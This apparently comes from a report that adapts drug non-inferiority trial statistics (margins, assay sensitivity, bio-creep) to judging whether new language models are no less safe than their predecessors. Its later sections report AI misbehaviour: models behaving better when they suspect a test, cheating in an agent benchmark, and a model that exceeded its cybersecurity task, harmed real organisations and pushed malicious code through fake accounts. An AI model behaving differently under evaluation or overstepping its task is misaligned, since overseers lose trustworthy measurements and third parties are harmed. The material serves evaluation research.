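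The FDA is stricter about M1 than M2 because M1 is based on evidence, while M2 is a judgement. It would rarely accept a drug that might have lost all of the effect, but it might accept one that could have lost 52% of it when the limit was 50%.

The usual rule for heart drugs is to preserve half the effect. The FDA concedes that this is partly because preserving 60% or more would require impractically large trials, so the rule reflects practical limits as well as patients' needs. Axelsson calls the rule widespread but concludes that no rule of thumb suits every trial.

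### Two ways of using past trials

Reteplase passed by the fixed-margin method, also called 95–95 because it uses two 95% confidence intervals. The European Medicines Agency works through another example in the draft replacement for its 2005 guideline. The outcome in that example is a score on which higher is better.

1. Past trials put the existing drug 13 points above placebo, with an interval from 10 to 16. M1 is the lower end, 10.
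2. The researchers decide to preserve at least 60% of the effect, so the margin is 40% of 10, or 4 points.
3. In the new trial, the new drug scores 5 points higher than the existing one, with an interval from 1 point worse to 11 points better.
4. The worst plausible loss, 1 point, is smaller than 4, so the new drug passes.

The synthesis method never sets a margin in points. It combines the old and new trials into one estimate and tests whether

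(T − C) + (1 − q) · (C − P) > 0

Here T, C and P are the average results for the new drug, the existing drug and placebo, and q is the fraction of the effect to preserve. With the same data and q at 0.6, the left-hand side is 5 + 0.4 × 13, or 10.2. Its 95% interval, 4.1 to 16.3, is above zero, so the drug passes again.

The methods differ in how they combine two sources of uncertainty. The standard error, a measure of the uncertainty in an estimate, is 1.53 for the old trials and 3.06 for the new one. To estimate the new drug's total effect over placebo, the fixed-margin method in effect adds the two standard errors, giving 4.59, while the synthesis method takes the square root of the sum of their squares, giving 3.42. The fixed-margin method is therefore harder to pass. If the new drug had scored only 1.5 points higher than the existing one, with the same uncertainty, it would have passed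 by synthesis and failed by fixed margin.

Drug companies and their statisticians have objected to the fixed-margin method. In its review of the FDA's 2010 draft, EFSPI (2025), a European federation of drug-industry statisticians, calls M1 "simply a nuisance parameter", a quantity that the analysis needs but that is of no interest in itself. EFSPI sees the real question as whether the new drug beats placebo, and considers it confusing to state the hypothesis in terms of M1. According to the trade publication Pink Sheet, PhRMA, the American industry's lobby, complained that the draft treated M1 as a fixed, known constant when it might not reflect the drug's true effect. The European Medicines Agency adds that the method's extra caution varies with the size of the new trial, so researchers can't know in advance how much protection they will get.

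The synthesis method has a more serious drawback for anyone who cares about the size of a loss, because researchers choose a fraction to preserve without saying how many points or deaths it represents. The European agency therefore considers only the fixed-margin method compatible with a clinically justified margin. The FDA generally wants researchers to use the fixed-margin method to rule out the loss of M1 but accepts the synthesis method for M2.

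Both methods rely on the constancy assumption that the existing drug works as well now as in the old trials. Julious (2011), in *The ABC of non-inferiority margin setting*, warns of "placebo creep", in which a drug's advantage over placebo shrinks over the years. An M1 from old trials is then too large, and a useless drug could pass. He suggests Bayesian methods, which can combine the old data with experts' opinions about what has changed.

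### Why preserving half is too lenient for a safety test

Neither agency's guidance covers language models, so using M1 and M2 in a safety test means extrapolating from drug trials. A helpful-only model can stand in for the placebo, with the harmful compliance that safety training removes as the "effect".

Suppose a test has 1,000 harmful requests. The helpful-only model complies with 80% of them and the reference with 5%. The effect is a reduction of 75 percentage points, and the lower end of its 95% interval is about 72. Preserving half of those 72 points gives a margin of 36, which would allow a new model to comply with up to about 41% of requests. A model that complied with 37% in this test would pass.

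A stricter fraction than half would have the same fault. Preserving 90% of the effect would still allow a compliance rate of about 12%. Any fixed fraction also gives a looser margin when the helpful-only model behaves worse, although each extra compliance does the public the same harm. A developer could widen the margin just by adding crude requests that the helpful-only model always carries out and the reference always refuses.

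The European Medicines Agency likewise says that a large loss isn't necessarily acceptable just because the existing drug has a large effect. In its pneumonia example, the FDA departs from the half rule for this reason. In old studies, between 31% and 82% of untreated patients died, compared with 5% to 17% of those given antibacterial drugs. Half the effect could have been much more than 10 percentage points, but the FDA considers a margin of about 10 appropriate. Even that is a lot when the outcome is death, since it could raise a death rate from 10% to 20%.

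A developer should base a model's margin on how much extra harm they are prepared to defend. A margin of two percentage points preserves about 97% of the effect in the example, but if users send a million harmful requests, it allows up to 20,000 compliances on top of the reference's 50,000. Whether that is tolerable depends on the requests, since 20,000 insulting jokes would be a nuisance but 20,000 sets of working instructions for poisoning someone would be a disaster.

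A developer can also work backwards from the number of extra harmful responses it would accept. If it receives 100,000 requests a month in a category of harm and would accept complying with at most 100 more of them, the margin is 0.1 percentage points. This calculation needs an estimate of real traffic, which a test can't supply, and a view of how much damage each harmful response does. The developer still has to judge how much damage is acceptable, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI doesn't specify a number for its own margin.

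The gap between the helpful-only model and the reference also has to be much wider than the margin. If the gap were only 3 points, a model with almost no safety training left could nearly meet a 2-point margin. The developer can measure the gap by running all three models on the same requests. The European agency considers this three-way design scientifically ideal for drugs but often hard to justify ethically. For models, the design makes most of the dispute over M1 irrelevant, because nobody has to assume that an old effect still holds.

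### Percentage points or ratios

A margin can be absolute, such as two percentage points, or relative, such as 1.4 times the reference's rate. If the reference complies 5% of the time, both of these margins set the limit at 7%, but at other reference rates the two limits differ.

| Reference's rate | Highest rate allowed by a two-point margin | Highest rate allowed by a ratio of 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
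| 40% | 42% | 56% |
| 5% | 7% | 7% |
| 0.5% | 2.5% | 0.7% |
| 0.01% | 2.01% | 0.014% |

In the last row, the two-point margin would let a rare harm become about 200 times as common. In the first row, the ratio would allow 160,000 more compliances per million requests.

The FDA prefers relative margins when the background rate changes between trials. Death rates after heart attacks were falling even in placebo groups, so a drug that prevented the same proportion of deaths would save fewer lives per hundred patients than before. The FDA therefore used a ratio for tenecteplase, another clot-dissolving drug. The existing drug, alteplase, cut the risk of death by at least 22%. Preserving half of that benefit allowed a risk of death with tenecteplase up to 1.14 times that with alteplase. The trial's upper confidence limit for this ratio was 1.104, and the FDA approved the drug.

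Safety tests have a similar problem because their difficulty varies. If a developer replaces simple requests with elaborate jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards), every model's compliance rate may rise, and a two-point margin set for the old test may no longer make sense. A limit set as a ratio may carry over better, but it doesn't show how many people a change would affect. The developer can cover both ends of the table by setting both limits and applying whichever is stricter.

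### Harms too rare for a margin

For some harms, no usable margin may exist. The FDA's example is aspirin for preventing death after a heart attack. Five of six large placebo-controlled trials favoured aspirin, but in the sixth and biggest, more patients died on aspirin (10.9%) than on placebo (9.7%). The pooled result was compatible with no effect, so there was no established aspirin effect (M1) for a new drug to preserve.

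The equivalent for a model is a catastrophe that neither the helpful-only model nor the reference ever causes in the test, such as giving decisive help with a biological weapon. The test then shows no effect of safety training on that harm. If the new model also causes none in 1,000 attempts, its true rate could still be as high as 0.37%, or 3,700 per million. A developer who could tolerate one per million would need about 3.7 million attempts without a failure to rule out a higher rate.

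When no trial of feasible size can rule out an important loss, the European Medicines Agency wants researchers to acknowledge that they can't show non-inferiority to the expected standard, instead of choosing a looser, "arbitrary achievable margin". A developer in this position could still measure something more common that leads towards the catastrophe, such as correct answers to individual technical steps. But a margin on the substitute protects people only if the substitute tracks the real harm, and nobody can check that for events that have never happened.

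### Several harms, and gains in capability

An overall comparison can miss a decline in one area, so a careful developer sets a margin of allowed loss for each harm. A demanding rule requires a new model to stay within the margin on every harm and do better on at least one.

The two halves of this rule need different statistics. Suppose there are ten harms and a model must pass a test on each. A model that exceeds the margin on even one harm has at most a 2.5% chance of passing that test, so its chance of passing all ten is also at most 2.5%. Requiring all ten passes also makes it harder for an acceptable model to get through. If such a model has a 90% chance of passing each test, and the tests are independent, it has only a 35% chance of passing all ten.

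"Better on at least one" has the opposite problem, because a model that is exactly as safe as the reference on all ten harms has a 22% chance of appearing better on at least one. A simple correction is to allow each comparison a 0.25% error rate instead of 2.5%. The FDA likewise advises researchers who make several such comparisons to use wider intervals and plan the order of the tests carefully.

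A new model may also be less safe but more capable, and the two agencies disagree about how to handle this kind of trade-off in drugs. The FDA allows a wider M2 if the new drug has an important advantage, such as fewer serious side effects. The European Medicines Agency doesn't accept an assumed advantage as a reason for a wider margin. It wants researchers to keep the usual margin, demonstrate the advantage in the trial, and then weigh it against the loss.

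The European rule suits models better. Nearly every new model is more capable at something, so if capability widened the margin, nearly every release would qualify for a wider margin. The users who gain from a better coding assistant are often not the people a harmful answer would hurt. Greater capability can also make each failure worse, because a stronger model's instructions are more likely to work. A new model with a 5% compliance rate may therefore do more damage than the last model did at the same rate, which is a reason for a tighter margin.

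A model that refuses fewer legitimate medical questions may be worth a small rise in harmful answers. The developer can still release it, but should say that it failed the safety comparison and explain why the benefits justified releasing it anyway.

### Whether margins have protected patients

Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, tested how well researchers' chosen margins prevent treatments from getting worse. They collected 174 non-inferiority trials, 62 from trial registers and 112 from four leading medical journals. For each, they simulated 10,000 trials with the same margin, number of patients and control-group results, drawing the true difference between the treatments at random. They then counted how many of the treatments that passed were truly worse than the existing one.

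The answer depends on how many new treatments are worse to begin with, so they tried three assumptions.

| Assumption | New treatments that are worse | Average share that are worse among those that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 50% | 36% |
| Moderate | 69% | 52% |
| Pessimistic | 84% | 68% |

The margins removed only a few of the worse treatments. Under the moderate assumption, a treatment that passed had a median 56% chance of being worse, and the chance was above 50% in 64% of trials. Researchers were more careful when the outcome was death, with a median of 41% compared with 58% for other outcomes. Industry funding made no difference.

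"Worse" here includes treatments that are worse by a trivial amount, which non-inferiority trials are designed to allow. The moderate assumption may also be too pessimistic, since Gladstone and Vach's earlier work found that new treatments in such trials were on average about as good as the old ones. The study shows that if most candidates are slightly worse, most of those approved under typical margins will be slightly worse too, and that these losses can add up when each approved treatment becomes the next comparator. It doesn't show that patients usually received unacceptable drugs.

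Gladstone and Vach propose a third limit, M3, to prevent this. It is the margin at which no more than half of the treatments that pass would be worse, even under the moderate assumption. Researchers would use the smallest of M1, M2 and M3. For a treatment that works in 90% of patients, M3 is 4 or 5 percentage points, depending on the size of the trial. The median margin in the trials with yes-or-no outcomes was 10 percentage points.

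A developer could calculate an M3 for models by estimating how often its past candidates turned out less safe than their predecessors. If a round of training aims only at capability, that share could be high, and the margin would then need to be tighter than one based only on how much harm is tolerable.

### Fixing the margin before the test

Suppose the reference complies with 50 of 1,000 harmful requests and the new model with 65 of another 1,000. The 95% interval for the increase runs from −0.5 to +3.5 points, so the new model fails a two-point margin. A developer who hadn't yet set a margin could now argue for four points, perhaps on the grounds that compliance would stay below 10%. Four points might have been a reasonable choice beforehand, but a developer who sets the margin after seeing the result can always choose one wide enough for the model to pass.

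Both agencies therefore want researchers to set the margin in advance. The FDA doesn't accept a finding of non-inferiority when researchers set the margin after seeing the results, for example to rescue a trial that failed to show superiority. The European Medicines Agency strongly discourages changing the margin later because it is hard to convince anyone that the data didn't influence the change.

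Developers could instead publish the interval and let readers apply their own margins. They should publish it anyway, since it shows how large the loss might be. But someone still has to decide whether to release the model, and that is usually the developer, who gains from a lenient reading.

Evaluators can still relax a margin they set in advance. The FDA wanted Xeloda, a cancer drug, to preserve at least half of an older treatment's survival benefit. One trial met this criterion, ruling out a loss of more than 39%, but the other could rule out only a loss of more than 90%. The FDA relaxed the criterion, noting that tumours responded more often to Xeloda and that the drug was chemically very similar to part of the older treatment. Because the criterion is on record, anyone can see that the agency made an exception and judge its reasons.

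For a model, the record should state the margin for each harm, whether it is absolute or relative, and which comparator and requests the developer will use. The European agency warns that a margin may no longer be appropriate if the existing drug performs differently from what researchers assumed. If a developer sets a margin of two percentage points expecting the reference to comply 5% of the time, and it complies 15% of the time, the test may be harder than planned or the reference's safeguards may have been switched off. The record should also state in advance whether such a result voids the comparison, because a developer who decides afterwards will know which answer favours the new model.

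## Running a comparison that could detect a worse model

Schumi and Wittes write that non-inferiority trials "tend to reward the careless". They imagine a drug trial so badly organised that half the patients in each group take the new drug and half take the existing one. Both groups will do about equally well, however different the drugs are. This mistake hurts a company that needs to show a difference, as in a superiority trial, but helps one that hopes for similar results, as in a non-inferiority trial.

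A safety test for models has the same weakness. If the judge (the person or model that decides whether a response is harmful) misses most harmful responses, a less safe model will look much like its predecessor. Adding more requests makes this worse because it narrows the interval around an underestimated difference.

### When the existing drug doesn't work in the trial

Migraine prevention is a standard example of doubtful assay sensitivity. In *A victim of its own progress*, Lev, Borovoi and colleagues (2026) report that about 21% of patients on placebo improve by at least half. An established drug may do no better than placebo in a particular trial, for instance because patients joined during an unusually bad spell and would have improved anyway, and an inert new drug could then pass a comparison with it.

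The choice of patients and outcomes can have the same effect. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* (Mo, Lim and colleagues, 2020) points out that adults in malarial areas often recover by themselves, so a drug that fails in children can look excellent in adults. It also describes a trial of drugs for irregular heartbeat in intensive care that counts all deaths within 30 days. Many of those patients die of sepsis or other causes that neither drug could prevent, which makes any difference between the drugs harder to detect.

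Harmful requests that every model refuses are like the adult malaria patients. A test can also be too hard. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) once misconfigured a cybersecurity test, which made it impossible to solve. The test exposed one model's persistent attempts to cheat, but it could not have been used to compare how well two models solve such problems.

### When the effect has changed since the old trials

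Infectious diseases show how the constancy assumption can fail. As bacteria become resistant, an antibiotic that cured most patients in its original trials may cure far fewer today, in which case matching it no longer means much. Schumi and Wittes add that the general standard of care may also have changed since the original trials, and that this is very hard to measure.

A stored model doesn't change, but the people attacking it learn new methods. Suppose that last year a helpful-only model complied with 80% of harmful requests and the comparator with 5%. With this year's jailbreaks, those rates rise to 85% and 60%. A new model that also complies with 60% is no less safe than the comparator, but safety training now prevents only 25 percentage points of harmful compliance instead of 75. A developer who tests only with last year's requests won't detect this decline.

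Reusing the comparator's old score causes a different error. Suppose the comparator scored 5% a year ago and the new model scores 4% today, which looks like progress. If the developer has since switched to a more lenient judge, the comparator might score only 2% today, half the new model's rate.

Experience with earlier models can still be useful evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses it to argue that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in current models. One limitation the report lists is that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

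### Adding a model that should fail

The usual remedy in drug trials is the three-way design, which adds a placebo group. If the existing drug beats placebo, the trial could detect an effective treatment, so the researchers can compare the new drug with the existing one. If it doesn't, they can't conclude anything from the two drugs' similar results. In migraine trials, a placebo group usually goes 12 to 24 weeks without preventive treatment. To reduce this ethical concern, Lev and colleagues propose shorter placebo periods with rescue medication and rules for leaving early.

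A helpful-only model can replace the placebo, but it is usually so much worse than the comparator that a couple of dozen requests can tell them apart. Telling them apart rules out a completely broken test, but it doesn't show that the test could detect a two-point loss.

To check that the comparison can detect a worse model, the developer needs a model that is only slightly worse, such as a checkpoint from partway through safety training or a copy with a fault trained into it. The developer also needs separate evidence that this model is worse. The developer should discard the test unless the whole 95% interval for the difference between this model and the comparator lies above zero. It isn't enough for the worse model to fail the non-inferiority test, because nearly every model fails when the test is small.

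With 2,500 requests per model and a comparator at 5%, a known-worse model at 7% would meet this condition about 85% of the time, and one at 9% would almost always meet it. A model worse by about twice the margin is therefore a practical choice, because a sound test will rarely fail the check by chance. This rule is an extrapolation from three-arm drug trials, which use a placebo rather than a slightly worse drug.

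### Running both models under the same conditions

The developer should run the comparator again whenever it tests a candidate, with the same requests, tools, time limits and judge. If it runs the two models over the same days, in random order, a fault in an outside service will affect both. The judge shouldn't know which model wrote a response.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) note in *When LLMs get significantly worse* that the same model can respond differently depending on the hardware, the software and the other requests it is processing, even with random sampling turned off. Testing the comparator against itself is an easy way to find out how much disagreement to expect when the model hasn't changed.

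Attack effort is harder to match. A 2025 British government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, says that the time experts needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. In a one-hour test, the older model would fail and the newer one would pass, but in a full day the experts might break both. The developer therefore has to set the time limit in advance and let the attackers adapt their methods to each model, since attacks tuned on the old model will often work less well on the new one.

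### How many requests are enough

The number of requests depends on the comparator's harmful-compliance rate p, the margin M, and two error rates. One is the chance of passing a model that is worse by exactly the margin, usually 2.5%. The other is the chance of failing a model that is equally safe. If the developer accepts a 10% chance of that, the test has 90% power. When each model gets its own set of requests, the number needed per model is approximately

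n = (1.96 + 1.28)² · 2p(1 − p) / M²

The 1.96 comes from the 2.5% error rate and the 1.28 from the 90% power. The term 2p(1 − p)/n is the variance of the difference between the two measured rates. For a 5% rate and a two-point margin, n is 10.5 × 0.095 / 0.0004, or about 2,500. For a 1% rate and a half-point margin, n is about 8,300.

Many safety tests are smaller than this. With 1,000 requests per model, an equally safe model would meet the two-point margin only 54% of the time, and with 100 requests only about 10% of the time. The formula assumes that the two models are equally safe. The developer needs only about 1,000 requests if the new model's true rate is 4% instead of 5%, but about 10,900 if it is 6%, which is still within the margin.

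Testing both models on the same requests reduces these numbers. The difference between their compliance rates then depends only on the requests where one model complies and the other doesn't, so the developer can replace 2p(1 − p) with d, the share of such requests. If each model complies with 5% of requests, and the other model also complies with 60% of those, d is 4% and n falls to about 1,050.

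| Comparator's rate | Margin | Requests per model if failures are unrelated | Requests per model if 60% of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 points | 2,500 | 1,050 |
| 5% | 1 point | 10,000 | 4,200 |
| 1% | 0.5 points | 8,300 | 3,400 |
| 0.1% | 0.1 points | 21,000 | 8,400 |

Even when the two models' failures are unrelated, testing both models on the same requests halves the number of requests someone has to write, from 5,000 to 2,500 in the first row.

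The saving can be larger when the new model is a close copy of the old one. Kübler and colleagues studied compressed models, which typically get about half the test questions right and disagree with the original on about 10%. At those rates, matching the answers question by question cuts the variance to a fifth. In one case, compression lowered a Llama model's accuracy by 0.79 percentage points. The drop was hard to distinguish from noise when the two scores were treated as independent, but matching the answers gave a p-value of 0.00002. They report that their method can detect drops as small as 0.3%.

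Their test is designed to detect a worse model, not to show non-inferiority. To support the claim that a model is "no less safe", the developer has to combine the matched answers with a margin, as Hong and colleagues do.

Kübler and colleagues also recommend removing questions on which the models are unlikely to disagree. They cut one benchmark almost in half while keeping most of the useful questions. In a safety test, the developer would also have to adjust the margin. A margin of two points on 2,500 requests allows 50 extra failures. If the developer drops 1,500 requests that both models are sure to refuse, the margin must rise to five points to allow the same 50 failures on the remaining 1,000.

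Human labelling often costs more than running the models. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) points out that no one needs to label a question if both versions give the same final answer, because the label can't change the difference in accuracy. An AI judge then predicts the outcome of each remaining question before human labelling begins. For safety tests, the saving is greatest where both models plainly refuse. Two long answers to a dangerous question will seldom be identical, so someone still has to read both.

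All these figures are valid only if the requests are independent. If the 2,500 requests are really 250 requests, each worded ten ways, and the results for different wordings of the same request have a correlation of 0.5, the full set provides about as much information as 450 independent requests.

### Runs that make two models look alike

Mo and colleagues report that if 10% of patients in a non-inferiority trial take the other group's treatment instead of the one they were assigned, the chance of wrongly declaring non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to 8–10%. This happens because crossover makes the groups more alike. When a tenth of each group crosses over, the difference between the groups shrinks by a fifth.

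A model comparison can have similar faults. In the table, the true harmful-compliance rate is 7% for the new model and 5% for the comparator, so the new model is worse by exactly the two-point margin. Each model gets 2,500 requests.

| Fault in the test | New model's measured rate | Comparator's measured rate | Chance that the new model passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0% | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| 10% of each model's requests go to the other model | 6.8% | 5.2% | 9% |
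| 20% of runs crash and count as harmless | 5.6% | 4.0% | 10% |
| A filter blocks half of all requests to both models | 3.5% | 2.5% | 55% |

The first fault has a close parallel in a real product. Many users thought that Anthropic's Fable 5 had become less capable in July 2026. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that the model hadn't changed, but a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to the older Opus 4.8. Anyone comparing the two models through the product would have credited some of Opus 4.8's answers to Fable 5. Paddo adds that in Anthropic's own attack tests of Fable 5.1, every successful attack ran on the fallback model. A developer therefore needs a record of which model answered each request.

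Filters also complicate the comparison, because they may be part of the product customers use. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes them as the same model with different safeguards, and says that Fable 5.1's classifiers will block some harmless requests. A comparison with the filters on can show that the product is no less safe, but the developer has to repeat it with the filters off to find out whether the model itself is less safe.

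Leaving out the failed runs can introduce a different bias. Mo and colleagues describe an arthritis trial that compared continuous treatment with gradually reduced doses. In the reduced-dose group, 37% of patients went back to continuous treatment because their disease was poorly controlled. Analysing only the patients who kept to their assigned treatment could leave the reduced-dose group with milder cases, which would make reduced doses look better than they are. Counting everyone in their original group mixes the two treatments, which could also favour reduced doses. Both analyses found reduced doses non-inferior, but both may have been biased towards that result.

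An agent's runs can fail for reasons related to its safety. Suppose the new model tries riskier plans than the old one, and risky plans crash the test software more often. Leaving out the crashed runs, or counting them as harmless, would then hide much of the new model's worst behaviour. The best remedy is to repair the software and run the affected requests again on both models. If some failures remain, the developer can report the result with and without them. Schumi and Wittes note that European regulators require a drug to pass both analyses.

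The developer also has to settle these rules and the statistical method before seeing the results. The choice of method can decide whether a model passes. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) tests whether compressed coding models are non-inferior to more precise versions, with a margin of three points that it describes as "chosen after seeing the data". For two of the three model sizes it reports, one standard method gives a p-value of 0.051 and another gives 0.041, so at the usual cut-off of 0.05 those models fail by the first method and pass by the second.

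### Models that recognise the test

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases. At that rate, a test with 2,500 requests would include only about 100 runs in which the model didn't consider this. If suspicion makes a model more careful, a comparison with an older model that suspects less can fail to show that the newer model is worse.

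Suppose that both models misbehave 1% of the time when they suspect a test. When they don't, the old model misbehaves 10% of the time and the new one 15%. The old model suspects a test in 40% of test runs and the new one in 96%. The old model's measured rate is then 6.4% and the new one's is 1.6%. The new model seems to misbehave about a quarter as often, but in ordinary use, where neither model suspects a test, it misbehaves 1.5 times as often. Testing with more requests would make the developer more confident in the wrong result.

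There is some evidence that this happens. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that adding a line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but cut Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 cheated 23 percentage points less than its predecessor without the line and 46 points less with it, so telling the models about the test doubled Fable 5.2's apparent advantage. These figures come from one environment and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative.

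The bias is likely to favour new models in many comparisons, because newer models are better at recognising tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each family of closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest did best. These scores measure how well models recognise tests when asked, which may differ from how often they suspect one unprompted. *EvalDetectBench* also found that questions that worked well for one model could do little better than chance for another, so asking two models the same questions may not compare their awareness fairly.

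Believing that it is being tested can also make a model behave worse. In a cybersecurity evaluation by AISI, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its task and affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model thinks it is in a simulation.

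Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in this investigation, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether improved training or greater awareness of being tested explains the difference, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anyone comparing a model with Mythos 5 would face the same uncertainty.

A helpful-only model can't reveal this problem because it complies with harmful requests whether or not it suspects a test. The test will distinguish it from the comparator even if the candidate behaves well only because it suspects a test. A better check would use a known-worse model that recognises tests about as often as the candidate and behaves better when it does. If that model looks as safe as the comparator, the developer should discard the test.

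Developers can also measure suspicion directly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the Beam model mentions being tested during safety evaluations and during ordinary use. The rates were similar except on a jailbreak test, which suggests that most of the evaluations didn't look artificial to the model. But the report warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

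A developer could also change the models' awareness of being tested and rerun the comparison. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that misbehaviour reliably increased when OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, removed signs of this awareness from models' reasoning. The developer could do the same to both the candidate and the comparator, or add and remove an explicit mention of testing, as peralice did. If the difference between the two models changes by more than the margin, the original result isn't good evidence of non-inferiority.

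Sometimes no available test is good enough. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its results unreliable.

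## How small losses add up over generations

A developer can set a sensible margin, run a sound test and still release a model slightly less safe than the last. If that model becomes the next comparator, the next test can let through a further slight loss, a problem known in drug trials as bio-creep. In *Non-inferiority trials*, D'Agostino, Massaro and Sullivan (2003) warn that it could continue until the controls are no better than placebo, but consider it easy to prevent by always comparing against the best treatment.

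D'Agostino and colleagues report that the FDA had until recently used a wider margin for antibiotics with lower cure rates: 10 percentage points for cure rates above 90%, 15 points for rates between 80% and 90%, and 20 points below that. Under this rule, an antibiotic that cured 91% of patients could be replaced by one that cured 81%, then 66%, then 46%, with each drug staying within its margin. The FDA dropped the rule and moved towards 10 points for all antibiotics. Smaller margins are expensive for drug companies because they require larger trials. At a cure rate of 70%, a trial needs about 400 patients with a 15-point margin but about 900 with a 10-point one. According to Gladstone and Vach, members of the US Congress later raised concerns about this kind of decline, which led the Government Accountability Office to review the FDA's use of non-inferiority trials.

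*Current issues in non-inferiority trials* (Fleming, 2008) gives an example from antifungal drugs for patients with fever and a weakened immune system. The first drug was approved in the 1970s after trials with fewer than 100 patients, which gave no reliable evidence that it worked. A second drug matched it, and each succeeded in 49% of patients. A third, voriconazole, succeeded in 23.7% of patients, compared with 30.1% for the second drug, and the 95% confidence interval for the loss ran from 0.1 to 12 percentage points. An FDA advisory committee found this evidence inadequate in 2001. If the margin had allowed a loss of up to 15 points, voriconazole would have passed, and an even weaker fourth drug could then have passed by comparison with voriconazole.

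### Why "not much worse" doesn't carry over

If each release may be at most one point less safe than the previous one, the losses can add up. Model B can be one point worse than model A, and C one point worse than B, which leaves C two points worse than A. With a margin of m, a series of K releases can lose up to K·m. Requiring each release to be safer than the previous one prevents this, because if B is safer than A and C is safer than B, then C is safer than A.

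Creep would be impossible if a developer measured every model exactly, allowed no loss, and always used the same measure. Each model would be at least as safe as all its ancestors. But tests are finite, so a developer who allowed no loss would pass an equally safe model only 2.5% of the time. Developers therefore need a margin, and may be tempted to try several candidates. They also change their tests, often for good reasons.

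### Using up the margin

Suppose the original model complies with 5% of harmful requests. A margin of one percentage point and a limit of 1.2 times the comparator's rate both allow the first successor to reach 6%, but they allow different rates for later successors.

| Releases after the original | Highest rate with a one-point margin | Highest rate with a ratio of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 6% |
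| 3 | 8% | 8.6% |
| 5 | 10% | 12.4% |
| 10 | 15% | 31% |

Losses can compound when each new drug only has to preserve half of its predecessor's effect. If every drug keeps exactly half, the fourth successor has about 6% of the original's effect. Resetting the reference policy after each round of training has a similar result, since K rounds with penalty β can move a model as far as one round with penalty β/K.

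These are worst cases, and a series is unlikely to reach them. A model that is worse by the full margin has a 2.5% chance of passing, so ten such passes in a row are practically impossible. Models with smaller losses pass much more often. With a one-point margin and 100,000 requests per model, a model that is 0.6 points worse than a comparator with a 5% rate passes about 98% of the time. A larger test rejects models outside the margin more reliably, but it doesn't prevent creep because it also passes nearly all models inside the margin.

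Losses can grow larger when patients in a trial don't take their assigned treatment. Mo and colleagues consider a chain of four new treatments that are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% less effective than the original standard of care. When every patient takes the assigned treatment, even the first has a 2% chance of being accepted. When 30% of each group take the other group's treatment, the fourth has a 7% chance of becoming the standard. If each trial independently had a 2.5% chance of accepting an inferior treatment, all four would be accepted in about one of every 2.6 million chains.

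### Testing several candidates

With a two-point margin and 2,500 requests per model, a model that is one point worse than a 5% comparator will pass about a third of the time. If a developer tests five such models independently, the chance that at least one passes is 88%. Reusing one comparator score for all five tests makes the results depend on each other, which lowers that chance to about 70%.

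Suppose this happens in every generation. The developer tests five candidates, each one point worse than the current model, and keeps the current model if none of them passes. After ten generations, the harmful-compliance rate will have risen from 5% to roughly 12%. The developer doesn't have to intend this, because choosing the candidate with the best safety score looks responsible even when all the candidates are equally unsafe and their scores differ only by chance.

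Each attempt costs a drug company more, but there are many companies. Fleming calculates that an antibiotic that cures 70% of patients, when the standard cures 80%, has an 18% chance of passing a trial with 300 patients and a 15-point margin. If five companies each tested such a drug, the chance that at least one passed would be about 63%.

### Changing the measure

A series of models can get worse even when each one beats its predecessor outright in a perfectly accurate test. This can happen when, for example, the developer tests for harmful medical advice in one generation and for help with fraud in the next.

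| Model | Harmful medical advice | Help with fraud | Release test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 5% | None (the original) |
| B | 4% | 9% | Medical advice: safer than A |
| C | 8% | 8% | Fraud: safer than B |

C is less safe than A on both measures. Each release claim was true, but together the claims imply nothing about A and C.

Real tests usually change less abruptly, but even a small change in a definition can break the chain of comparisons. Researchers in the two later antifungal trials defined persistent fever differently. The second drug succeeded in 49% of patients in one trial and 30.1% in the other, so no one could say how far voriconazole's 23.7% fell below the first drug's 49%. Fleming notes that researchers later proposed another definition that might be more meaningful to patients. He argues that under this definition the next drug would have to prove superior to its comparator,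 because nobody could assume the comparator's old effect held for the new outcome.

Safety benchmarks can disagree about whether a change is an improvement. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that, after fine-tuning on school mathematics problems, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters had a harmfulness rate well below the original model's on one set of harmful requests, SORRY-Bench, but above it on another, BeaverTails-Intent. A developer who switched from BeaverTails-Intent to SORRY-Bench between generations could record an improvement that came mostly from the switch.

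Running the old and new models on the same test makes that comparison fair. But if the requests, the judge or the reward model used for scoring change every generation, the developer has no common measure for models several generations apart.

### How much drugs have crept

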